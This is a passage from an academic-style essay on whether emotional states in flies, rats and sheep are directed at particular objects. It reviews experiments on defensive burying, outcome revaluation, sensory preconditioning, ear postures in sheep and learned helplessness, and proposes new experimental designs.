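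They should also be especially reluctant if they had simply learned to avoid the winner. Yurkovic and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of learning and memory. *Dopamine modulation of sensory processing and adaptive behavior in flies* describes later work by Kim and colleagues, who found that repeated defeats leave males with a long-lasting aversive memory that depends on particular dopamine neurons. A loser with such a memory could avoid the winner while calm, just as the man in the park still avoided the dog a week after it lunged at him.

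The 2006 comparison can't show whether the difference shrank as the state faded, because it was made after only one interval, 30 minutes. By then the loser may no longer have been in any special state. Hoopfer and colleagues saw signs that the state they had produced with light was already weakening after ten minutes. The opponents may not have been well matched either, since a winner might recognise the male he has just beaten and behave differently towards him. The loser could then be reacting to that behaviour.

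Blocking the loser's memory would not show which of the two explanations is right in flies. A loser that was afraid of one opponent in particular would also have to remember which one it was, so without the memory the difference would disappear under either explanation. *Remembering the opponent* describes experiments of this kind on zebrafish. The fish fought less when they met the same opponent again one, two or three days later, but not when they met a new one. If they received a drug that disrupts memory straight after the first fight, they treated the familiar opponent as a stranger. A difference that lasts three days is very probably due to memory and not to a single long episode of fear. To choose between the explanations in flies, researchers would need to change the state without affecting the memory.

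Until someone does this, an undirected state together with memories of particular opponents is enough to explain the results on flies. This explanation also requires fewer new assumptions, because there is independent evidence for both the state and the memories.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

In *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators*, de la Flor, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that laboratory flies keep away from caged jumping spiders, even though the flies' ancestors had lived without predators for decades. Suppose researchers put two such spiders, A and B, in cages at opposite ends of an arena. The spiders are equally large and active, but the cages look or smell different enough for a fly to tell them apart. In the morning, the researchers frighten the fly by jerking spider B towards it. Once the fly is calm, they do the same with spider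 A. The fly now has a bad memory of each spider, but only A caused its present state. For half of the flies, the spiders swap roles.

The researchers then measure how far the fly stays from each spider in three conditions. In the first, they leave the state alone. In the second, they lower it by silencing the neurons that sustain it. In the third, they let it fade and then raise it again by activating those neurons with light. The table shows whether the fly should stay further from A than from B.

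| | State caused by A | State lowered | State raised again with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undirected state, equal memories** | No | No | No |
| **Undirected state, stronger memory of A** | Yes | Yes, unless too little to detect | Yes |
| **State directed at A** | Yes | No | Perhaps |

The fly might remember A better because that fright was more recent. If so, it should usually stay further from A even when the state is low. The third condition is necessary because fear might multiply a difference in memory that is too small to detect in a calm fly. The effect of that difference would disappear when the researchers lowered the state, just as the effect of a directed state would, but it would return when they raised the state again.

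The last entry in the table is uncertain because the light might restore the fly's agitation without restoring whatever linked that agitation to A. It would be strong evidence of a directed state if the fly stayed further from A in the first condition only. If it also did so in the third, either explanation could be right, and the researchers would have to trigger the state with something unrelated, such as air puffs. These should bring back the effect if it comes from a stronger memory, but not if it comes from a fear of A.

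Lowering the state would be the hardest part. Hoopfer and colleagues silenced or destroyed P1 neurons but could not show that flies need them for ordinary fights. The pCd neurons may be a better choice, since their continuous activity underlies the lasting state, but that state concerns courtship and aggression. Replacing the spiders with two rival males might therefore be easier, as long as neither male could fight back or treat the fly differently because of their earlier encounter.

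There may also be no single state to lower. In *Deconstructing a behavioral state*, Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues (2026) found that the lasting changes in roundworms after repeated unpleasant stimuli involve several groups of neurons that work in parallel, each adding up recent stimuli in its own way and controlling different features of behaviour, such as speed or sensitivity to the next stimulus. If flies are similar, silencing one group might slow a fly without making it less wary. Experimenters working with flies would therefore have to check that their intervention changed how far the fly stayed from spiders in general before comparing A with B. They would also need to show, in a separate learning test, that flies can tell the two cages apart. Otherwise, a fly that treated both spiders alike might be afraid of A in particular but unable to recognise it.

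## Can a rodent's state be directed at something?

A rat that gets an electric shock from a prod on its cage wall often goes back and buries the prod. John Pinel and Dallas Treit described this behaviour, known as defensive burying, in 1978. The rat heaps bedding on that prod and can leave an identical one alone, so burying looks much more like a response to one particular thing than a fly's running when a shadow passes over it. But the rat might do this only because it remembers that the prod hurt, and remembering that is not the same as having an emotion about the prod.

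### One prod out of two

In the basic experiment, bedding covers the floor of the cage and a prod wrapped in bare wire sticks out from one wall. The rat touches the wire and receives a single shock. It then typically faces the prod from a distance, moves towards it, and pushes and sprays bedding at it with its snout and forepaws.

*Burying as a defensive response in rats* (Treit, 1978) reports several controls. When only one of two identical prods shocked a rat, the rat buried only that one. Rats shocked through a grid did not bury the prod, so a shock alone was not enough. Rats buried the prod that had shocked them even when tested 20 days after the shock. Moving the prod or changing its brightness before the test disrupted the burying, which suggests that the rats recognised it by its position and appearance.

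Burying is also too flexible to be a simple reflex. In *Conditioned defensive burying in rats*, rats that had only blocks picked them up in their teeth and placed them one at a time around the prod, even when they first had to fetch the blocks from the back of the chamber.

Beninger, MacLennan and Pinel (1980), in *The Use of Conditioned Defensive Burying to Test the Effects of Pimozide*, tested whether a shocked rat buries any prod it meets next or mainly the one that shocked it. They ran two experiments with 48 rats each. They held half of the rats so that a forepaw rested on the wall prod when it delivered the shock. The other half received a similar shock from a hand-held prod at the opposite end of the cage. A day later, each rat went back into the cage with only the wall prod present. The rats it had shocked spent significantly longer burying it and built higher piles at its base. The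 other rats also buried it a little, possibly because it resembled the prod that had shocked them.

Modaresi (1982), in *Defensive behavior of the rat in a shock-prod situation*, questioned whether the rats were burying the prod. He objected that earlier studies had timed how long rats spent moving bedding without explaining how observers judged which way it moved. Modaresi divided the floor into quarters, each with 100 grams of bedding, and weighed the bedding afterwards. After a shock, the quarter with the prod contained about 150 grams on average, but only 12 of the 27 rats covered the prod completely, and 10 left it entirely exposed.

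In a second experiment, Modaresi's rats tended to push bedding towards the front of the cage even before any shock, perhaps to block their view of the experimenter. The rats that had become used to a prod on the back wall before it shocked them ended up with *less* bedding in the prod's quarter of the cage than at the start.

Beninger and colleagues' two groups faced the same prod in the same place and differed only in which prod had shocked them, so a preference for the front of the cage can't explain the results. But Modaresi's results mean that a heap of bedding near a prod may not have been aimed at the prod.

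Even when a rat clearly aims its behaviour at an object, its state may not be about that object. *Rats exposed to traumatic stress bury unfamiliar objects* describes experiments in which rats received shocks in the presence of a large, conspicuous object, which the experimenters put into their home cages 28 days later. Rats that had received 3-milliamp shocks spent 40 per cent of a five-minute test burying it, while unshocked rats hardly buried it at all. But the shocked rats also buried objects they had never seen before. Their burying had a target each time, but the target was whatever unfamiliar object was there, much as the male flies lunged, after ten minutes alone, at an opponent that had done nothing to them.

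### Remembering the prod and fearing it

The 20-day delay is good evidence of memory, but it makes the rat's emotional state harder to interpret. The rat was presumably not afraid for the whole 20 days. More likely, the sight of the prod frightened it again. In that case, the rat buried the same object that triggered its new fear, so the experiment couldn't show whether the fear was about the prod or merely caused by it.

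Burying seems to depend on a state as well as on memory. Treit later found in *Conditioned defensive burying* that a single injection of an anti-anxiety drug quickly suppresses it. One way to apply the target-specific test would be to check whether the drug reduces the difference between how a rat treats the prod that shocked it and an identical one.

A smaller difference in burying between the two prods would not be enough, however, because a drug that halved a general readiness to bury things would also halve that difference.

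Beninger and colleagues' experiments with pimozide, a drug that blocks the action of dopamine, give some support to the idea that memory and readiness are separate. Rats given the drug before the test buried the prod less, but they also moved less in general. Rats given it only before the shock buried the prod about as much the next day as undrugged rats did, so they had evidently learned which prod to bury even though the drug was making them sluggish. The rat could therefore identify the prod from memory, while something much less specific determines how vigorously it acts on that memory.

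*Ventral Pallidum GABA Neuron Inhibition Augments Context-Appropriate Defensive Responses to Learned Threat* reports that silencing GABA neurons in the ventral pallidum increases defensive behaviour in rats. The experimenters tested rats with a probe that had shocked them and with a sound that had accompanied foot shocks. If silencing these neurons makes a rat both bury the probe more and react more strongly to the sound, the neurons probably affect a state that isn't about either threat in particular.

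### Changing what an outcome is worth

In a revaluation test, experimenters look for a representation of something that is not there. They change the value of an absent outcome and see whether only the responses tied to that outcome change. With food, the test has three steps:

1. The rat learns that one action produces one food and a second action produces another.
2. The experimenters take away the means of performing both actions, and make one of the foods less attractive.
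3. They let the rat perform the actions again, but deliver no food, and compare how often it performs each one.

Experimenters withhold food in the last step because otherwise the rat could taste the food, dislike it, and learn to stop. A rat that presses a lever purely out of habit should press as much as before. A rat that feels generally ill or less hungry should do less of everything. But if the rat has some representation of what each action produces, it should cut back mainly on the action that used to produce the spoiled food.

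Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported an experiment of this kind in 1985. *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments* (Rescorla, 1996) describes a demanding later version with 16 rats. Half earned food pellets by pressing a lever and sugar solution by pulling a chain, and the other half had the rewards swapped. Then, for eight days, both actions produced a third food instead. Rescorla next removed the lever and chain and gave the rats one of the two original foods, followed by an injection that made them ill. On alternate days they had the other food without an injection. After five rounds, the rats that had fallen ill after pellets left an average of 4.3 out of 5 pellets uneaten.

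When the lever and chain came back, the rats performed the action that had once produced the spoiled food less often than they performed the other. No rat had ever fallen ill after pressing the lever or pulling the chain, and it had been more than a week since either action had produced that food. The rats must have combined what they had learned about the action with what they later learned about the food. This is good evidence that they represented a particular kind of food in its absence.

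Fullness can have this effect without illness. Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, let rats eat as much as they wanted of one food for an hour and then gave them ten minutes with both levers. Healthy rats pressed less on the lever that had produced that food than on the other.

Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala pressed the two levers about equally. But when Corbit and Balleine offered them food directly, they ate less of the kind they had just filled up on than of the other. They could tell the foods apart and had lost interest in the one they had filled up on, but this did not affect which lever they pressed. Corbit and Balleine suggest that these rats may still have linked each lever to a food, but not to how good that food was. Alternatively, the rats may have been pressing out of habit.

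### Wanting pellets and being stirred up by food

Signals for food can have both specific and general effects on an animal. Corbit and Balleine separated these effects in a second experiment. Rats learned to press two levers, each producing a different food. In separate sessions, they learned that two sounds predicted the foods from the levers and that a third sound predicted a food neither lever had produced. The experimenters then played the sounds while the rats had access to a lever, but delivered no food.

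| | Sound for a food that one lever produced | Sound for a food that neither lever produced |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy rats** | More pressing on the matching lever | More pressing in general |
| **Damage to the basolateral amygdala** | No preference for the matching lever | More pressing in general |
| **Damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala** | More pressing on the matching lever | No clear increase |

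Each kind of damage removed one effect and spared the other, so the specific effect can't just be a stronger form of the general one. Each group had only 10 to 12 rats, but the pattern also helps explain why earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which part of the amygdala mattered.

The general effect can be compared to a mood, since a sound associated with one food makes the rat work harder for another food that the sound doesn't predict. The specific effect looks more like a state with an object. But Corbit and Balleine point out that, in other experiments, spoiling a food did not reduce the specific effect of the sound that predicted it. The sound seems to remind the rat of the food, and so of the lever that produces it, even if the rat no longer wants the food. In this test, then, identifying a food and motivating the rat may be separate effects. That is close to Shargel's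 account of human emotion, in which fear creates urgency but other processes determine the target.

The experiment with full rats is harder for that account to explain. When a rat tires of pellets, it presses less for them but not for sugar, so the change is in the value of one particular food. At least some of a rat's motivation therefore has an object. But this motivation is a desire for food, and Shargel never denied that desires have objects.

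The distinction also bears on whether hunger and thirst are about anything. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained mildly thirsty rats to work for a sweet or starchy drink and then made them much thirstier. The rats worked harder only if they had already had that drink while very thirsty, so thirst affected their behaviour through what they had learned about a particular drink. This is more complicated than Paul and Mendl's example of scalability, in which a hungry rat presses a lever faster, as if more of the drive simply produced more of the behaviour. The result fits the view that a drive has no object of its own but strengthens separate desires that do, although it seems to strengthen only desires for things the animal has learned are valuable in that state.

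### From wanting to fearing

Philosophers often explain an intentional action by a belief and a desire. A man opens the fridge because he believes there is beer in it and wants a beer. A rat that passes a revaluation test has something similar, namely information that pressing the lever produces pellets, and a current valuation of pellets. To test for that information more strictly, experimenters can deliver pellets whether or not the rat presses. A rat that was pressing *in order to* get them should stop.

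This stricter test has no obvious counterpart for emotion. The man in the park does not become afraid because he believes that fear will keep the dog away. Fear involves taking the dog to be dangerous, which is information about the situation, not about what the response will achieve. If an experiment found that a rat buries a prod to stop it delivering shocks, it would show that burying is an intentional action, but not that the rat is afraid. A calm rat might do the same, just as a calm electrician covers a bare wire.

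The valuation part transfers better to animals. A man's fear should fade if he learns the dog has no teeth, and an animal's fear of a signal should likewise depend on how bad it takes the signalled event to be. This dependence was the best reason for accepting Ortony's view that an emotion inherits the object of its appraisal.

Rescorla and Cunningham (1978), in *Recovery of the US representation over time during extinction*, studied how rats represent a feared event. They measured fear by conditioned suppression, the degree to which a signal interrupts ordinary activity such as pressing a lever for food. Their four experiments relied on two earlier discoveries. The first was that after a rat has learned to fear a signal followed by shock, and has then lost that fear because the signal was presented alone, a few shocks without the signal can bring the fear back. The second was that the fear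 does not return if, after those shocks, the rat meets another frightening signal that is not followed by shock.

On the usual interpretation, the separate shocks strengthen the rat's representation of shock, and the second signal weakens it again when no shock follows. Because both signals draw on this representation, a change in it affects the rat's fear of either. Alternatively, the extra shocks may leave the rat generally agitated and ready to fear anything that has frightened it before, and the second signal may calm it down when no shock follows. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when the experiment uses only one kind of feared event, because both predict changes in the response to every signal for shock.

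A test like the one with pellets and sugar would need two feared events. Suppose a tone predicts a shock and a light predicts a loud blast of noise. The experimenters play the blast by itself repeatedly until the rats no longer mind it, then present the tone and the light, each on its own.

| If fear depends on | Fear of the tone | Fear of the light |
|---|---|---|
| **How agitated the rat is in general** | Falls | Falls |
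| **The signal alone, with no representation of what follows** | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| **The particular event the rat expects** | Unchanged | Falls |

The last pattern would be the rat's equivalent of learning that the dog has no teeth. It would be good evidence that the rat's fear, while the light is on, depends on an evaluation of one particular event. We would learn less from it about fear that continues after the light goes off, when a state with an object is easiest to confuse with a state without one. To test that lingering fear, the experimenters would have to change the value of the blast after the light had gone off and see whether the fear subsided, using rats whose lingering fear came from the tone as a comparison.

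### Fear of a sound that never came with a shock

In The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck—and how to move it forward*, a neuroscientist recalls that merely walking past a school bully's house brought on a wave of anxiety. The house itself was harmless. It elicited the anxiety, but the anxiety was about the bully. Rats can do something that looks similar in a procedure called sensory preconditioning.

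Wong, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe*, played rats a sound and then showed them a light, neither of which was unpleasant. A day later, they paired the light with a shock. Two or three days after that, they played the sound alone, and the rats froze, although the sound had never been followed by a shock. Rats that had heard the sound and seen the light several minutes apart froze much less. These rats had also learned to fear the light, so a general spread of fear from the light cannot by itself explain the extra freezing in the first group. The experiment used 30 rats in four groups, and the effect was larger after 32 pairings of sound and light than after 8.

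The sound could frighten the rat in two ways. The rat may link its memories during the test, when the sound makes it expect the light and expecting the light makes it expect the shock. Or it may have associated the sound directly with the shock earlier, because the light reminded it of the sound when the light and shock were paired. It would then not need to link the memories during the test.

Wong and colleagues found that rats can link a sound to a shock either while learning that a light comes with the shock or later, when tested with the sound, depending on how many times the sound and light were paired beforehand. While the rats were learning about the light and shock, the researchers used a drug to block certain receptors in the perirhinal cortex, a region that stores the link between sound and light. After 8 sound-light pairings, the drug disrupted later fear of the sound, as expected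 if the rats were associating the sound with the shock during that learning. After 32 pairings it did not, which suggests that these rats were linking the memories during the test. The researchers propose that more pairings teach rats the order of events, and a rat that knows the light comes second has no reason to think of the sound when it sees the light.

The two explanations have different implications for what the fear is about. If the rat associates the sound directly with the shock, the sound is an ordinary danger signal that it learned about in an unusual way. If the rat works from the sound to the light and from the light to the shock, the sound is more like the neighbour's remark about the savage dog, because it frightens the rat by making it expect something else. In that case, the rat should stop fearing the sound once it learns that the light is now harmless, just as the man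 should stop being afraid when he hears that someone has caught the dog. A rat with a direct association should still fear the sound.

*Neural mechanism underlying cognitive operations in emotional learning systems* (Gu, 2024) examines how the brain produces such inferred fear. Gu recorded from neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of male and female rats over several days. Some neurons that responded to both the sound and the light during the first stage later also became part of the response to the shock. Blocking the connection from this region to the amygdala abolished fear of the indirectly associated signal but not of the signal paired with the shock. When Gu presented the indirect signal alone until the rats stopped fearing it, they still feared the direct one.

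These results make it unlikely that inferred fear is just a weaker version of ordinary learned fear, since the two depend on different connections. They also show that rats can revise one part of what they know about a threat without losing the rest. But they concern how the rats come to be afraid, and leave open whether the fear is directed at anything. The rats expressed their fear in much the same way whatever they expected. An expectation of shock could also cause an undirected state of fear, just as believing you are late can cause a headache.

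Freezing is a particularly poor guide to what an animal fears, because it has no direction. Anderson and Adolphs describe how prey animals freeze when a predator is far away, which helps them avoid detection, and run when it gets close. A running mouse heads in a particular direction, but a frozen one looks much the same whether it is afraid of a hawk, a cat or an unexplained noise.

### The same freezing, different brain activity

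Brain recordings might distinguish states that behaviour does not. Casanova, Pouget and colleagues (2024), in *Threat-dependent scaling of prelimbic dynamics to enhance fear representation*, recorded from the prelimbic cortex, another part of the prefrontal cortex. They could always tell from its neurons' activity whether an animal was freezing, but the activity quickly shifted to a different pattern when a frightening stimulus suddenly appeared. The same behaviour could therefore accompany different internal states.

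The difference in activity could reflect how much threat there was rather than what the threat was. An animal that freezes in a place where something bad once happened may be less afraid than one that has just heard a danger signal. To show that the activity depended on what the threat was, the researchers would have to compare two equally frightening threats.

*Learned and inferred valence arise from interactions between stable and dynamic subnetworks* comes closer to separating the identity of a stimulus from how threatening it is. The experimenters taught animals to fear tones of certain pitches, then recorded from the prelimbic cortex while the animals heard those and other tones. One group of neurons seemed to respond to features of a specific tone. Another seemed to reflect how threatening the animals had learned to find a tone, and responded similarly to different tones that frightened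 them about equally.

If these two groups do separate jobs, a defender of undirected emotion could say that the second group carries the fear and the first only represents what the animal hears. An opponent could reply that the fear consists of both working together and is therefore about the tone. Recording more neurons won't settle this, since both sides accept that the brain contains both kinds of information. A more informative test would be whether the activity still encodes the tone's identity after the sound stops, and whether that information then affects what the animal does. While the tone is playing, the animal can keep track of it without any emotion, just as the courting male fly can follow a moving dot by sight alone.

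### What two prods could show

The revaluation experiments are the clearest evidence that rodents represent absent things. Rescorla's rats represented the particular food that an action had previously produced, and Wong and colleagues' rats, after enough practice, probably expected a shock because of a sound that had never been paired with one. Defensive burying shows that a rat can remember a particular prod and distinguish it from an identical one. None of these experiments shows that an *emotional state* is directed at an object, because in each case an undirected state could have accompanied a separate memory or expectation.

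Burying is the best place to look for a directed state, since it has a direction and an anti-anxiety drug can suppress it. The two-spider experiment proposed for flies could be adapted to rats with two prods. Prod B shocks a rat in the morning, and once the rat has calmed down, prod A gives it an equally strong shock. The cage must have no bedding until after the second shock, or the rat might bury B before then. The prods should be equally far from the front of the cage, because of the preference that Modaresi found, and they should swap roles for half the rats.

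As with the spiders, the rat might bury A more than B only because it remembers A better. So the experimenters let other rats calm down after both shocks, then frighten them with a loud noise until they are as willing to bury things as the first group. If these rats prefer to bury A just as strongly, the preference comes from memory, and fear only makes them more willing to bury things. If they bury both prods equally, while rats still frightened by A concentrate on A, memory alone can't explain the difference. A few other checks would still be needed, for instance that the noise hadn't distracted the rats from telling the prods apart. But a rat that passed would be treating one thing differently because its present fear is about that thing, which neither the shaken honeybees nor the defeated flies have been shown to do.

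## Can appraisal be measured without words?

A rat that buries one prod and leaves another alone can tell them apart, but its burying doesn't show how it evaluated either of them. The rat may have registered only that the prod hurt, or it may also have registered that the shock came without warning or that it couldn't stop the shock. Psychologists can ask people about such evaluations. With animals, they have to keep the event the same, change one appraisal variable, such as familiarity or control, and see whether the response changes.

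Appraisal theories predict that responses will differ in kind, not only in strength. If the man in the park has a stick, for example, they predict that he will shout at the dog instead of running, even if he finds the dog just as unpleasant. An animal that only reacts more strongly when it loses control of an unpleasant event may just find the event worse, and two of the emotion primitives, valence and scalability, already cover that.

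### A scarf above the trough

A group at the French agricultural research institute INRA ran a series of such experiments on sheep. While a sheep ate alone from a trough, they lowered a piece of cloth beside it at 88 or 6 centimetres per second. *On the way to assess emotions in animals* (Désiré, Veissier and colleagues, 2004) found that suddenness made lambs startle and raised their heart rate. Novelty made them turn towards the object and increased the activity of the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. *Appraisal process in sheep (Ovis aries)* (Désiré, Veissier and colleagues, 2006) combined the two variables. Lambs that saw something both sudden and unfamiliar had a larger rise in heart rate and turned towards it more, so each variable changed the effect of the other.

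Suddenness is a poor test of appraisal, because a cloth falling fast is a physically different stimulus from one falling slowly. Veissier, Boissy and colleagues (2009), in *Animals’ emotions*, accept that detecting suddenness may take only automatic processes. Familiarity is a better test, because animals can be shown the same object and differ only in their past experience of it. Boissy, Aubert and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive sciences to relate ear postures to emotions in sheep*, trained 16 ewes with a white scarf and 16 with a flat square of the same cloth, until the ewes no longer stepped back from it. They then showed all 32 ewes the scarf. The table gives the average time, in seconds, that the ewes held their ears in each position during the half minute after the scarf first appeared.

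| | Level | Backward | Asymmetric | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow, familiar scarf** | 20.3 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| **Fast scarf** | 16.8 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| **Slow, unfamiliar scarf** | 8.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 12.2 |

Compared with the slow, familiar scarf, the fast one mainly increased the time the ewes held their ears asymmetrically, while the unfamiliar one mainly increased the time they held them raised or backward. These differences are hard to explain by arousal alone, because more of one reaction would not produce the other. In the next three sessions, the ewes trained with the square reacted to the slow scarf much as the others did, presumably because they had got used to it. The fast scarf continued to make ewes hold their ears asymmetrically.

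Boissy and colleagues suggest that backward ears express fear, raised ears anger and asymmetric ears surprise. But in their own data, ewes that saw the unfamiliar scarf held their ears raised for more than twice as long as they held them backward, and a slowly descending scarf is unlikely to make a sheep angry. Raised ears could just mean that the ewe is looking and listening. Ear positions may therefore reveal something about how a sheep appraises an event but not which emotion it has.

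The researchers also varied what sheep expected. In a study of 22 ewes, some learned to break a light beam with their muzzles for 50 grams of pellets, and the others learned to do so for 10 grams. When the larger reward dropped to 10 grams, the ewes used to 50 grams held their ears asymmetrically or backward for longer than those that had always received 10 grams. Veissier and colleagues report that the drop also raised heart rate, whereas an increase in the reward had much less effect.

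The results on predictability are less consistent. The 2004 experiments found no clear evidence that lambs could detect whether an event was predictable. But Greiveldinger, Veissier and Boissy (2007), in *Emotional experience in sheep*, found that lambs startled less and had weaker heart responses when a light warned them of a sudden event. Other lambs bleated less and left less food when the event came at regular intervals than when it came at random. These results suggest that lambs can use a signal or a rhythm to predict an event, but a weaker startle differs from a stronger one only in degree.

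### Who can stop the air?

To study control, researchers often use a yoked design, in which two animals go through the same unpleasant events but only one can stop them. When that animal stops an event, it stops for both. Any difference between the animals should then be due to control rather than to the amount of exposure.

Greiveldinger, Veissier and Boissy (2009), in *Behavioural and physiological responses of lambs to controllable vs. uncontrollable aversive events*, exposed lambs to a blast of air and a grate that blocked access to food. They taught some of the lambs to stop the air and open the grate by putting their muzzles into an opening. Seven lambs learned this fully and six partly, and the experimenters paired each with an untrained partner. The trained lambs were more willing to enter the arena, stay there and eat. But the air made all the lambs point their ears backward and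 raised their heart rates, and these reactions were weaker only in the lambs that had fully learned to stop it.

Other reports from the group describe a difference in kind. According to Veissier and colleagues, sheep with control pointed their ears forward when the air started, and sheep without it pointed them backward. The yoked sheep also bleated four times as often. Boissy and colleagues report a similar difference in ear position. They give the number of ewes as 24 in one place and 26 in another, and Greiveldinger's 13 pairs also make 26. The reports may therefore describe the same sheep. If so, they are conflicting accounts of one experiment and don't replicate each other.

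Even a clear difference in ear position could have a simpler explanation. A ewe that knows how to stop the air may point her ears forward when it starts because she is looking for the opening. Boissy and colleagues allow that raised ears might show preparation to act rather than anger. A fairer comparison would be with yoked ewes that had learned to put their muzzles into a similar opening when the air started, but for a reward unrelated to stopping it.

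### Learned helplessness

The best-known yoked experiment is Martin Seligman and Steven Maier's 1967 study of dogs. According to *A systematic study of learned helplessness in Drosophila melanogaster* (Yang, 2015), one group of dogs could end electric shocks by pressing a lever, while a second group received the same shocks but could not end them. The researchers then put both groups in a box where any dog could escape shocks by jumping over a low partition. The dogs that had lacked control tended to stay where they were. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness because they thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference.

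Researchers have since studied learned helplessness mostly in rats and mice. Yang describes a procedure in which rats receive foot shocks over 40 minutes and, a day later, can end further shocks by pressing a bar. Only 15 to 20 per cent of rats fail often enough to count as helpless. But without partner rats that can stop the first set of shocks, such a procedure can't separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of the shocks themselves. The review *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* reports that uncontrollable stress strongly activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a region of the brainstem, and that inhibiting this region with drugs can prevent the later effects.

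Maier and Seligman revised their account in 2016. Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016), in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, report that the two now attribute the dogs' failure to passivity, not to associative learning. This affects how to interpret a yoked experiment in which the yoked animal becomes passive and its partner doesn't. The yoked animal may have registered that it had no control. But prolonged shocks might make any animal passive unless it registers that it *does* have control. In that case the active animal would have made the appraisal, and the passive one would not have appraised its control at all.

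### Flies that stop trying

Yang, Bertolucci and colleagues tested flies with heat in *Flies cope with uncontrollable stress by learned helplessness* (2013). If a fly gets hot whenever it stops walking, it soon starts again. When walking doesn't affect the heat, the fly stops responding to it, walks slowly and takes long rests.

Batsching and colleagues repeated the experiment with electric shocks. A shock began when one fly, the master, had rested for a second, and ended when it walked. Its yoked partner received the same shocks whatever it did. After 20 minutes, the researchers watched 220 pairs for ten minutes without shocks. The yoked flies were less active, walked more slowly and paused for longer than the masters, which walked much like flies that had never received a shock. Yoked flies also took twice as long to leave the box for a lighted tube. In a test with 58 pairs, the yoked flies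 at first failed to avoid the half of the box where they received shocks, but they improved in the second round.

Batsching and colleagues argue that lack of control must be responsible, since flies detect heat and electric shock through different receptors and the two had nearly the same effects. But the heat and shock experiments share a design flaw. The masters received heat or shocks only while resting, whereas the yoked flies also received them while walking and might have learned to walk less. The researchers think this very unlikely but accept that they can't exclude it.

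The fly studies disagree about resting and sex differences. The 2013 paper reports that helpless flies rested more often. Batsching and colleagues found fewer but longer pauses, and say the earlier work found the same pattern. Yang cites a thesis by Bertolucci in which uncontrollable heat impaired later learning only in females, whereas Batsching and colleagues found effects on walking in both sexes, though weaker in males.

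The most important disagreement is about whether the effect carries over to other situations. In the 2016 study, the difference between masters and yoked flies remained when the flies were picked up and put back in a shock box, but disappeared when they were moved to a heat box of similar size. The two groups did not differ in courtship either. Yet according to Yang, a 1996 study by Brown found that flies that had been unable to escape shaking in a maze were still slower to escape 12 hours later in a different apparatus. Ries, Hermanns and colleagues (2017), in *Serotonin modulates a depression-like state in Drosophila responsive to lithium treatment*, shook flies over three days and found a general loss of voluntary activity, which lithium could suppress. That loss may be due to prolonged stress rather than lack of control.

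### Appraisal or a lesson about the box?

The yoked flies may have learned only that walking in that box doesn't stop shocks. All of their lasting impairments appeared in the shock box or on the way out of it, as we would expect if they had learned only about the box. Baciadonna and colleagues urge caution before treating the effect as a central emotional state, and suggest that "learned thanatosis" (learned death-feigning) may be a better name than learned helplessness.

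An appraisal theorist could accept that the flies learned this and call it a simple appraisal of control, since an appraisal can be a stored evaluation. The disagreement is then about what else the learning affects. A fly that has learned only that one action is useless should perform that action less. If the learning works as an appraisal in an emotion, it should also change responses that never affected the shocks, such as heart rate or reactions to an unrelated threat. The lambs' heart rates are better evidence of this wider effect than the flies' walking, because walking was the action that failed.

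### The circularity objection

A researcher who says that a ewe put her ears back because she appraised the air as uncontrollable is reasoning in a circle if the ewe's ear position is the only evidence for the appraisal. Moors accepts that nobody can observe appraisal directly and that researchers must infer it from responses. A response without an appraisal would not refute most appraisal theorists, since they allow for other causes. Moors recommends testing particular links instead, such as whether a setback to a person's goals makes the frowning muscle contract.

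The yoked experiments are not wholly circular, because the experimenters decide which animal has control before they measure anything. The experiments can show that having control affects the ears or the heart, but they can't show by themselves that the animal evaluated its control and that this evaluation caused the response.

The sheep studies show, at most, that sheep can make the evaluations that despair and boredom would require, not that any sheep has been in either state. Veissier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sheep can feel both. In people, they say, uncontrollable and unexpected events cause despair, and an overly predictable environment causes boredom. Their evidence for both emotions in sheep is that sheep respond to suddenness, familiarity, predictability, expectation and control. They acknowledge that their step from appraisals to feelings is a postulate.

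To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need to measure what the animal has registered separately from its reaction. Greiveldinger's experimenters could do this with lambs by observing how well each had learned to stop the air, without relying on its ears or heart rate. The lambs that had learned best reacted least. But the experimenters didn't choose which lambs would learn best, and calmer animals may be better learners.

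It would help to separate the control an animal has from the control it has registered. Experimenters could teach all the lambs to stop the air, then disconnect the mechanism for half of them. At first, these lambs should react as if they still had control. Their ears and heart rates should change only after they had tried the opening and failed, and should change sooner in lambs that gave up sooner. Batsching and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse by giving yoked flies control over the shocks. For the first five minutes, these flies behaved as if they were still yoked, then gradually came to behave like masters. This suggests that the flies responded to the control they had registered, but the evidence was again how they walked.

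Researchers could also use a link found in one situation to predict responses in another. If backward ears mean that a sheep has registered a lack of control, they should appear when a gate that it has learned to open gets stuck, even though no air is involved. Paul and Mendl (2025) argue in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* that researchers must identify an animal's state in other ways, such as by the situation it is in, before they can validate a facial or vocal sign of it.

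Brain activity could provide further evidence if researchers found a signal that differed between animals with and without control, even when their movements and shocks were the same. If they blocked this signal in an animal that kept stopping the shocks, and it became as passive as its yoked partner, they could explain its passivity by a missing appraisal that they had identified separately from the passivity itself. Blocking the dorsal raphe nucleus is less informative, because it might prevent helplessness by interrupting the effects of an appraisal or of stress in general.

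### Losing control without an object

An animal may register a loss of control and still be in a state that isn't about anything in particular, like the jumpiness of the woman who got home safely from the dark street. The 2013 fly study describes learned helplessness as having a cognitive component and another that is "possibly mood-like". An experiment showing that the cognitive component is an appraisal would not show that the other component has an object.

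Batsching and colleagues found that lack of control affected flies in the box where they had received shocks but not in other surroundings. This could mean that the flies' state had an object. But if the flies had learned something about the box, that would explain the difference without any directed state. The state may also have ended when the flies left the box.

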